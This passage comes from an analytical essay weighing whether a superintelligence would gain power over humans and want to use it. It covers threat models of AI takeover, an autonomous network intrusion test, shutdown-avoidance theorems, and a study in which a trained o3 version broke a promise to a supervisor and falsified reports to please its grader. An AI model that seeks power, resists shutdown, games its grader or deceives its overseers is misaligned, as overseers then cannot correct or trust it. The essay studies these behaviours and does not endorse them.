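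Many people already think states endanger humanity. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. So it isn't absurd to call states an existential risk. But they are dangerous because of their weapons and rivalries, not because they are more intelligent than their citizens, so the danger doesn't show that the ape comparison is sound.

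### Companies staffed by AI

Most reasons why companies are safer than a superintelligence depend on their having human employees. The 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies in which AIs do all the work, including the management. The essay is speculative and gives only a 25% chance that such companies would work roughly as it describes. The AIs it describes can do almost anything a human can, but they don't have to be more intelligent than the best humans.

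Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive. The copies would share aims, so they wouldn't advance their own careers at the company's expense, and a central system could absorb what each one learned. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI made coordination much cheaper, companies would probably grow much larger. According to the essay, this growth has a limit, because a very large company needs profits and losses to detect when its plans have stopped making sense.

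The point about coordination would then be much weaker, though copies can also agree on a mistake. In 2025, when models were much less capable than today's, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and later gave the shopkeeper a chief executive that was also Claude. The chief executive approved far more of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers than it refused.

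An automated company would also have no employees who might refuse an order, as Petrov in effect did. Developers could train the AIs to refuse, and the AIs might do so more reliably than people. But if the training failed, it could fail in every copy at once.

Human shareholders might still own the company, but according to the essay they would know "roughly nothing" about what it was doing, while its managers would know everything. The shareholders would be in much the same position as the four-year-old Louis XIV. Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a related worry about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI tried to seize power.

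Automated companies would still have rivals, including governments with AI of their own, that could stop any one company from taking over. These rivals would protect people's influence only if some of them still depended on humans or reliably acted for them.

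## What power requires besides intelligence

The transfer premise is that something far more intelligent than humans would gain power over them comparable to the power humans have over apes. But gaining power takes more than intelligence. Even a brilliant engineer can't build a dam without knowing where the rock is solid, paying for the concrete, getting permission to block the river, and organising several thousand workers. A superintelligence would also need knowledge, resources, access and coordination. Defenders of the premise think that enough intelligence would let it acquire all of these, while critics think it would acquire them slowly, or only if people allowed it.

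### Money, allies and rights

Grace points out that money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty and freedom from discrimination all help people gain power, and that AI systems may have little of any of these. An AI system can't own a house, vote or sue anyone. If it does a lawyer's work, the fee goes to the company that runs it. It might still gain a little influence while working, for example by writing an advertisement that sells the product and also slightly serves its own aims.

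Even if having power helps a side gain more of it, the more intelligent side might not overtake one that starts with far more power. Grace knows of no reason to think that intelligence eventually outweighs every other starting advantage.

AI systems might gain power through compound growth. Suppose that they own one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and increase it by 50% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. They would own half of everything after about 25 years. If their wealth grew by only 5% a year, this would take nearly 480 years. A lasting advantage in growth eventually overcomes any head start, but only if the systems can keep and reinvest what they earn, which they can't do if their owners take all the profit.

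Grace adds that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody can be sure of their goals. If a system is only slightly better than a person with good software, an employer who cares about trust may prefer the person. Choosing the person would cost the employer much more if the system were a hundred times better.

### The amount of thinking

The short version of the argument also leaves out how much thinking AI systems would do in total. Grace says that all AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

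Only some of the thinking that AI systems do would go into gaining power. Suppose they do as much thinking as 100 million people, and half of it is done by systems that pursue goals. Suppose also that 1% of that half serves the systems' own goals instead of their users', and that a tenth of this 1% goes into gaining power. That would equal 50,000 people working full time on a takeover, or half the workforce of the Manhattan Project. The figures are invented, but they show that AI systems could do what people want almost all the time and still put a great deal of effort into gaining power.

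These 50,000 would also have to work together. If the effort were split among thousands of systems with different aims, it would be more like 50,000 people each seeking power for themselves. Copies of one system might cooperate more easily because they have a lot in common. But so do soldiers in the same army, and about half of all attempted coups since 1950 have failed. Plotters have to recruit in secret, and it is hard for them to trust the promises of people who are breaking an oath.

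Timing also matters. Grace thinks that if AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for the first few decades, people would get a lot of practice stopping small grabs for power before a large one became possible.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They think this distinction matters most and that the word "intelligence" hides it. Like Grace in her comparison of Alice and Bob, they attribute the power of modern humans to better tools rather than better brains. They count AI among these tools and compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

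dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks one diagram in the essay captures the heart of the disagreement. It shows a chain that leads from greater capability to greater power and then to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will be powerful, so they concentrate on making sure it wants the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the chain earlier, by stopping capable systems from becoming powerful. Companies can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other dangerous technology. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the future they expect, in which people and organisations stay in control and more and more jobs consist of supervising AI.

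They also expect change to be slow. In slides for a talk, Narayanan describes four stages, each of which takes time: inventing a method, building products that use it, early adoption, and the changes people make to benefit from the products. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings.

Slow adoption protects people from systems that need their cooperation, but it helps much less against a system that takes what it needs without their permission. So the disagreement depends largely on whether a capable system could get access that nobody meant to give it.

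### Three routes to competence

Hendrik Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to express the distinction in a model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Intelligence (*I*) is skill at picking out hypotheses that will pass a test, compared with other systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget.
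- Knowledge (*K*) is the relevant information the system can use.
- Control (*C*) is the range of actions it is able and allowed to take.

They combine into competence, which is the ability to have a large effect on the world:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

Each of the three terms represents a way to have an effect. An engineer who works out a new way to run a power station uses intelligence, knowledge and control (*IKC*). A technician who follows the manual needs only knowledge and control (*KC*). Someone of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship can ruin the country through control alone (*C*). Control appears in every term, so a system that can't act or communicate has no effect, however intelligent it is.

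The formula can't show how much intelligence matters compared with control, because its form fixes the answer in advance. It can be rewritten as *C* × (1 + *K* + *IK*). Even with perfect knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 only raises the part in brackets from 2 to 3. So intelligence can never increase competence by more than half, while doubling control always doubles it. Luuk offers the formula as a way of keeping track of the different routes, not as a measured law.

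It also describes a single moment, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect it to use its intelligence to get more knowledge and control. Luuk deals with this by listing six conditions that would together be enough for a fast takeover, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Someone builds a superintelligent system.
2. The system either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
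3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. Knowledge and control together make it competent enough to cause one.
6. It soon uses this competence to do so.

Luuk takes the sixth condition for granted and mainly disputes the third and fourth. New knowledge about the physical world usually requires experiments, which take time. Control over dangerous equipment can require several people's approval, so one persuasive conversation is not enough to get it. Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could also happen slowly, or by accident, without meeting all six conditions.

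### What better guesses are worth

Luuk also calculates how much time intelligence can save in research. A researcher has a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction *r* of them would turn out to be useful. With probability *b*, the researcher picks the best one. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and finds a useful one with probability *r*. The chance of success at each step is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Dividing the chance for a more intelligent researcher (*b*₁) by the chance for a less intelligent one (*b*₂) gives the speed-up:

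*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*]

Suppose a superintelligence picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, an ordinary researcher does so 10% of the time, and one hypothesis in ten is useful (*r* = 0.1). Then *M* is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If half the hypotheses are useful, guessing works well and *M* falls to 1.7. If only one in a hundred is useful, *M* rises to 8.3. As *r* approaches zero, *M* approaches its upper limit of *b*₁/*b*₂, which is 9.

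This ceiling depends entirely on how good the less intelligent researcher is, and nobody has measured *b* for human scientists. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the ceiling would be 90. If the less intelligent researcher could only guess, the ceiling would depend on how rare useful hypotheses are. If one in a million were useful, a superintelligence would be 900,000 times faster. A chimpanzee trying to do chemistry might be in this position. The formula therefore allows for a gap as large as the one between humans and apes, and gives a small gap only if humans are already fairly good at choosing hypotheses.

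Luuk says the ceiling is the same however hard the problem is, but this is true only if *b* stays the same as problems get harder. A good chemist may often know which experiment to try next in a familiar field and have almost no idea in a new one, while a superintelligence might do well in both.

### Simulated research

Luuk tested the idea by simulating researchers who had to make a series of discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. In the four main versions, the researchers started with 10% of the relevant knowledge, and there were nine worthless hypotheses for every potentially useful one. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Two versions also had ten points at which the researcher had to wait for approval, which made the test take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. The average times over 100 runs, in arbitrary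 units, were:

| | Ordinary (*b* = 0.1) | Superintelligent (*b* = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Without approvals, intelligence gave about the same relative advantage in both domains, but everything took roughly 100 times as long in the physical one. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units there, only slightly fewer than the superintelligent researcher. In the digital domain, approvals made the superintelligent researcher nearly five times slower but the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower, because the ordinary researcher was already spending most of its time on bad ideas. The superintelligent researcher still finished in about a third of the ordinary one's time.

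Luuk thinks these results are a problem for people who expect a fast takeover. In an easier version with no worthless hypotheses, the superintelligent researcher was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three worthless hypotheses for each real one made it 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary researcher slowed down much more, while the superintelligent one went from 12 steps to 13. A large advantage therefore requires a hard problem, and hard problems in the physical world usually require slow tests.

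This is a reasonable argument against a takeover within two weeks, but the transfer premise includes no timescale. If one unit is a day, the superintelligent researcher in the physical domain takes 2.7 years to finish and the ordinary one takes 24 years. A country that could do 24 years of weapons research in under three would have an enormous advantage over its rivals.

### Intelligence does more than choose

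The simulated researchers choose from a list of hypotheses that somebody else wrote, and each test takes the same time no matter who designs it. Real scientists also think of new hypotheses and find better ways to test them. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees seems to lie in these abilities. Chimpanzees never think of the germ theory of disease, for example, so getting better at ranking the hypotheses they do consider wouldn't lead them to it.

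A better idea can also make some discoveries unnecessary. People eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, without ever finding a good cure, so someone who had listed all the steps towards a cure would have greatly overestimated the work needed to eradicate the disease. Luuk's model excludes this possibility because it treats the number of discoveries needed as a property of the problem, which intelligence can't reduce.

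Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by saying that researchers have to test new methods too. That is true, but they may have to test each method only once. Suppose a project needs 100 one-day tests, and someone spends ten days validating a method that makes each test ten times faster. The project then takes 20 days instead of 100.

Working out the shape of one protein by experiment could take months or years. By 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, many of them accurately enough to replace at least some experiments. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about 50 years. A superintelligence might speed up research a great deal in fields where people have already collected the data, but much less elsewhere.

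*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives another reason to think that data matters. Benthall treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction and considers how a system could improve its own predictions. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until they reached the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently improve the assumptions it had before seeing any evidence, because it would need evidence to know which ones to change. To improve further, it would need more hardware or better data, both of which have to come from outside the system.

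Benthall infers that a system's intelligence is unlikely to explode through changes to its own program alone. But the limits of such self-improvement could be far above human ability, and AI systems don't have to improve alone, since companies spend huge sums on hardware and data for them.

### Fast feedback in a computer network

Luuk accepts that the argument about slow experiments is weakest in digital domains. A program looking for a flaw in other software can try something, see at once whether it worked, and try again thousands of times.

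Test results published in December 2026 give some evidence about how far this can go. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no human help, and the testers hadn't deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. In April, the best model had taken over the institute's smaller, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

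GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even so, the models gained access through their own ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction might lead one to think people could prevent that. The earlier model's failures suggest that greater capability made the difference. A real company would have people trying to stop the attack, and could use the same models to find and fix its weaknesses first. Access to a company's network is also much less than power over humanity.

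Some people would extrapolate from such results that every complicated system has a fatal flaw and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk replies that if this were true, no restrictions could keep people safe, and they would have to rely on the superintelligence having good aims. But the claim doesn't follow from superintelligence alone. The flaw has to exist, and the superintelligence has to be able to reach it and act before anyone responds. Luuk therefore recommends putting physical steps, such as keys that two people have to turn, between computers and dangerous equipment.

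### Access that people give away

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks a hostile superintelligence would probably fail to take over the world because it would need capital, have to deal with unpredictable systems, lack secret knowledge, and keep running into human oversight. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, alont replies to each point.

alont's example of an AI acquiring capital is Truth Terminal, an AI agent that came to hold over a million dollars in cryptocurrency after promoting a token on social media. This shows that people will give money to an AI, but a million dollars buys very little power, and a human looked after the wallet.

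On unpredictable systems, alont replies that a superintelligence would only have to do better than people, as in any contest, and people change the world without being able to predict it.

On secret knowledge, alont points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. What they stole saved the Soviet Union time, but the country didn't test a bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans, because it still needed uranium, factories and thousands of workers.

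The best evidence in alont's reply shows that people willingly give AI systems access to sensitive information. In a 2026 survey, 48% of employees admitted uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots. Samsung restricted ChatGPT after engineers gave it confidential source code within three weeks of being allowed to use it. They wanted help with their work, so nobody had to trick them. The more useful AI systems become, the more people will want to give them passwords, budgets and authority. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to weaken approval rules, since waiting for approval costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful, but many people will have a reason not to.

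alont compares oversight to a prison whose prisoner is more intelligent than all the guards and designers combined. Real prisons hold many people who are cleverer than their guards, because walls stop people however clever they are and one guard usually can't open every door. The comparison is more worrying if the prisoner also does the guards' paperwork and repairs the locks.

Ball could reply that alont takes the obstacles one at a time, whereas his own argument depends on their combination. If the obstacles were independent, a system with an 80% chance of getting past each of the four would have only a 41% chance of getting past them all. But a system that was very good at deceiving people could use the same skill to raise money, learn secrets and avoid oversight, so its overall chance would be closer to 80%.

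### The 168 Spaniards

People who think a small force can defeat a much larger one often cite the Spanish conquest of Peru. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca, while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Spaniards attacked Atahualpa's mostly unarmed attendants, killed thousands and took him prisoner, apparently without losing a man. A year later they entered the capital, Cusco.

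People disagree about how much this case supports the transfer premise. There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Incas. The Spaniards had horses, steel and guns, and they knew how Hernán Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler a decade earlier. They were also lucky that an epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed the previous emperor, and that his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Thousands of people who resented Inca rule then joined the Spaniards, and reinforcements arrived by sea. The last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

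The conquest is therefore poor evidence that intelligence brings power, but it does show that a group can start with very few people and still win. The Spaniards gained access to an empire's resources by capturing its ruler, Atahualpa. He continued to give orders from captivity, and his subjects brought Pizarro a roomful of gold. A superintelligence might similarly gain power by taking control of an institution that was already powerful. This would be hardest in institutions where no single person or account could give all the orders.

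Weapons have improved so much since 1532 that a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the Inca army. But these improvements haven't enabled a single soldier to conquer the world, because the soldier's opponents have modern weapons too.

### Systems that keep improving

Some defenders of the argument reply to Grace that the important question is whether any later system could overcome humanity, even if the first superhuman one couldn't. They can accept that an AI slightly more intelligent than a person would be short of money, allies and rights. But they argue that people will go on building more capable systems to do difficult things, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes tasks harder. If one party uses AI to plan its election campaign, the other needs AI that can beat it.

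This reply makes the details of Luuk's model less important, because a system that fails with too little data or too few copies may have a successor with plenty of both. The reply also points to a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need in *AI as Normal Technology* to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe. Their argument is strongest for the next few decades and applies much less to what might come after.

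But overcoming humanity also gets harder over time. People will have better AI tools, more secure computers and more experience of AI systems that misbehave. A machine that could have conquered the world of 2022 might fail in 2040, just as 168 men with swords and horses would fail against modern Peru. So defenders of the argument have to show that AI will improve faster than people's ability to control it.

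In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the difference between AI's capabilities and people's control over it a capability-control gap. They point out that a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean people have lost control, because existing safeguards may have been stronger than they needed to be. A gap that stays the same could already be dangerous. Nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and control, so nobody can say when one would overtake the other.

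Defenders of the argument have some reason to expect AI to improve faster than people adapt to it. A company can replace a model within months, while a government may take years to pass a law. People could keep up by using AI systems to supervise other AI systems. But they would then depend on the supervising systems, which would need extensive access and would have to be about as capable as the systems they supervised.

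## Whether a superintelligent system would have goals that conflict with ours

A machine that could take power from humans would still need a reason to do it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun both argue that people who fear superintelligence confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. Pinker says humans have both traits because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't determine what the end is. LeCun adds that the wish to dominate belongs to social species, in which high rank brings food and mates. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and he says they have no desire to dominate. The example isn't perfect, because adult males do fight over females. LeCun sees no reason why a machine would want high rank, since it has no ancestors who fought for it.

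Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* extends the objection to survival. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer kills crew members after it learns that they plan to disconnect it. According to the article, people who expect real machines to behave like this treat them too much like evolved organisms. A properly designed AI system has conditional goals that people outside the system control.

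This is a serious problem for the ape comparison, because its only example of a dominant species is a primate that evolved to compete. Defenders usually accept what Pinker and LeCun say about evolution, but answer that a machine could be dangerous without wanting to dominate. They support this with the two theses that Bostrom named in 2012, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

### Any goal with any intelligence

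According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It might understand chemistry, economics and human feelings better than anyone, and use all of this knowledge to make more paperclips. "Intelligence" here means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. (The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that the capability premise is about the same thing.)

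Pinker has in effect already accepted that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. On that view, intelligence gives a machine neither a wish to dominate nor a wish to be kind.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which any level of intelligence can be paired with any goal in every environment, from a weak one, in which the pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version. As an illustration, suppose that other agents can read a machine's program and refuse to trade with any machine whose overriding goal is to make paperclips. A paperclip maximiser might then get more paperclips made by changing its own goal. In an environment without such agents, it would have no reason to change.

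Even the strong version of the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. The name can be misleading because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, which would imply that knowing how intelligent a system is gives no information about what it wants. People sometimes go further and argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with it. This would follow if developers picked goals at random, but none of them do.

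Intelligence and goals might be connected in practice, for some good and some bad reasons. Nearly all developers want machines that people can live with, and how well training can achieve this is an engineering question, not a logical one. A system may also need something like human social feelings to predict people well. But a connection could instead make bad goals more likely. Bostrom suggested that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with all of this, so it gives people a reason to check a machine's goals but no estimate of how likely those goals are to be bad.

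### Means that serve almost any goal

The instrumental convergence argument is meant to show that even a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous. Bostrom argues that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

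This would answer LeCun, but Bostrom's formulation combines two claims: that these things would be useful to have, and that agents will pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop on the way and accumulate resources, because that would delay the milk.

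### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Each possible outcome gets a random number for how much Sia would like it. These numbers have the same average for every outcome and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. How much she likes one outcome gives no information about how much she likes another. Gallow then works out what Sia would do if she were perfectly rational.

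If Sia has only two options and makes a single choice, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are. With more options, or with further choices to come, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble averages over several outcomes, so it is less likely than a sure thing to be the best option (or the worst). In one of Gallow's illustrations, her chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.
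- She tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take one of five prizes but sees them on different days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she knows what is coming and each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day 80% of the time.
- She tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, but could first rewrite her desires so that she would certainly pick the first. Keeping her desires leaves her two possible outcomes to choose from, while rewriting them leaves one. If all three are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

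Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Playing allows more possible sequences of choices, so she is much more likely to play.

Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. An outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to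 keep its goals. Roughly, an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is never irrationally failing to pursue a goal it has.

Gallow's model is weakest in assuming that how much an agent likes one outcome gives no information about how much it likes another. Someone who wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one. Most of the desires the model allows have no such pattern, and it is hard to see why anyone would train them into a machine. More ordinary goals, such as making as much of something as possible, give an agent a much clearer use for resources. Gallow's results therefore show that a drive for resources doesn't follow from rationality alone, but they show much less about the goals real machines are likely to have.

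### When power is worth having

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops that assumption and finds more truth in instrumental convergence. Tarsney also draws an agent's preferences at random, but assumes only that no outcome gets special treatment, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

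Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. There are several ways to make "wider" exact, and Tarsney proves a different result for each:

| The stronger position offers | A random agent choosing between the two positions |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose the stronger one |
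| More than the weaker one in every direction, as extra money might | Is practically certain to choose the stronger one |
| Everything the weaker one offers, and more, once someone swaps the names of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger one as the weaker one |
| More in every direction, once someone swaps the names of some outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose the stronger one |

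Surviving usually increases an agent's power in the first sense, because a living agent has more options than a dead one. It can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same results as being dead, or it can choose to act.

Most real choices close off some options to open others, so one position is rarely better than another in any of these ways. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents would choose. Which position is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one to a 50% chance and leaves the others at one in six each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome should choose A, which guarantees success, over B, which gives it an 83% chance. An agent that would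 be happy with only one outcome should choose B, because its chance of success is 50% there and 33% in A.

Nearly every agent would have a use for near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could get the one it most wanted. Whether it would try to seize such power depends on the risk and on what it already has. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and its present life under human control at 0.6. It should make the attempt only if the chance of success is above 60%. If it values its present life at 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%.

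The transfer premise therefore affects the stakes premise. If a superintelligence could gain as much power over humans as humans have over gorillas, it would be in the situation where instrumental convergence is strongest. Tarsney thinks the thesis might be of relatively little help in predicting what AI systems would do in a world of many powerful rivals.

Tarsney's agents also have no direct aversion to seizing power, though real systems might. And one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering pizza and all would accept anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. They start to compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

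### From some power to all of it

Many people want more money and influence than they have, but very few would disempower humanity to get it. This is the main objection in Thorstad's (2026) *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which shares much of its argument with the earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The case for existential risk requires a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

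*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that scenarios in which AI turns on humanity tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have many. An agent with many goals is more likely to have one that a takeover would undermine. Machines may not have many goals, though, since they don't evolve as animals do.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that people often cite as proof that AI systems will seek power. The theorem covers an agent that maximises its total reward, counting later rewards for less, in an environment with a limited number of states. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. If one choice leads to a wider range of states than another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that choice as favour the other. For example, suppose the agent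 has to settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffled versions, so in the rest the agent does better by avoiding it.

Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' mathematics but points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. They only conjecture that agents would also tend to take resources at others' expense.

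Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most agents will go there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents will do.

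Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its values. Suppose Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

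This last objection also limits what anyone can conclude from Gallow's and Tarsney's random agents. Random preferences represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, and people are not completely ignorant about systems they train. Thorstad thinks today's language models understand human values too well to make the crude mistakes that people used to worry about. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew what people would want, but weaker evidence about how it would act.

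### Models that side with the grader

An experiment with OpenAI's o3 model shows why knowing what people want isn't enough. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

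In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model cares more about what its grader wants or what people want. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then did what it had learned the grader wanted, the original model probably cared more about the grader than about the people.

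They applied this method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They began with trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions chose the grader's preferred style more often than earlier ones did. The results changed much less across versions when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership.

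They then turned to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught the model | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

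The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a transcript Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late version recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

They checked the method on a different model, which Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. In a test of programming style, this model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and the increase was weaker in two of the four main coding tests. The tasks were mostly short, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The experiment also didn't use the version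 of o3 that OpenAI released.

The late version of o3 had apparently acquired a motive that its developers didn't intend, even though it had no evolutionary history. Trying to please the grader earns high scores on almost any task, so reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit whether or not anyone wants it. This weakens the inference from "machines didn't evolve" to "machines will want only what we tell them to want". It doesn't show that the unintended motives will be dangerous, and o3 wasn't trying to dominate anyone. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the grading, but they didn't test this on o3.

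### Conflict and destruction

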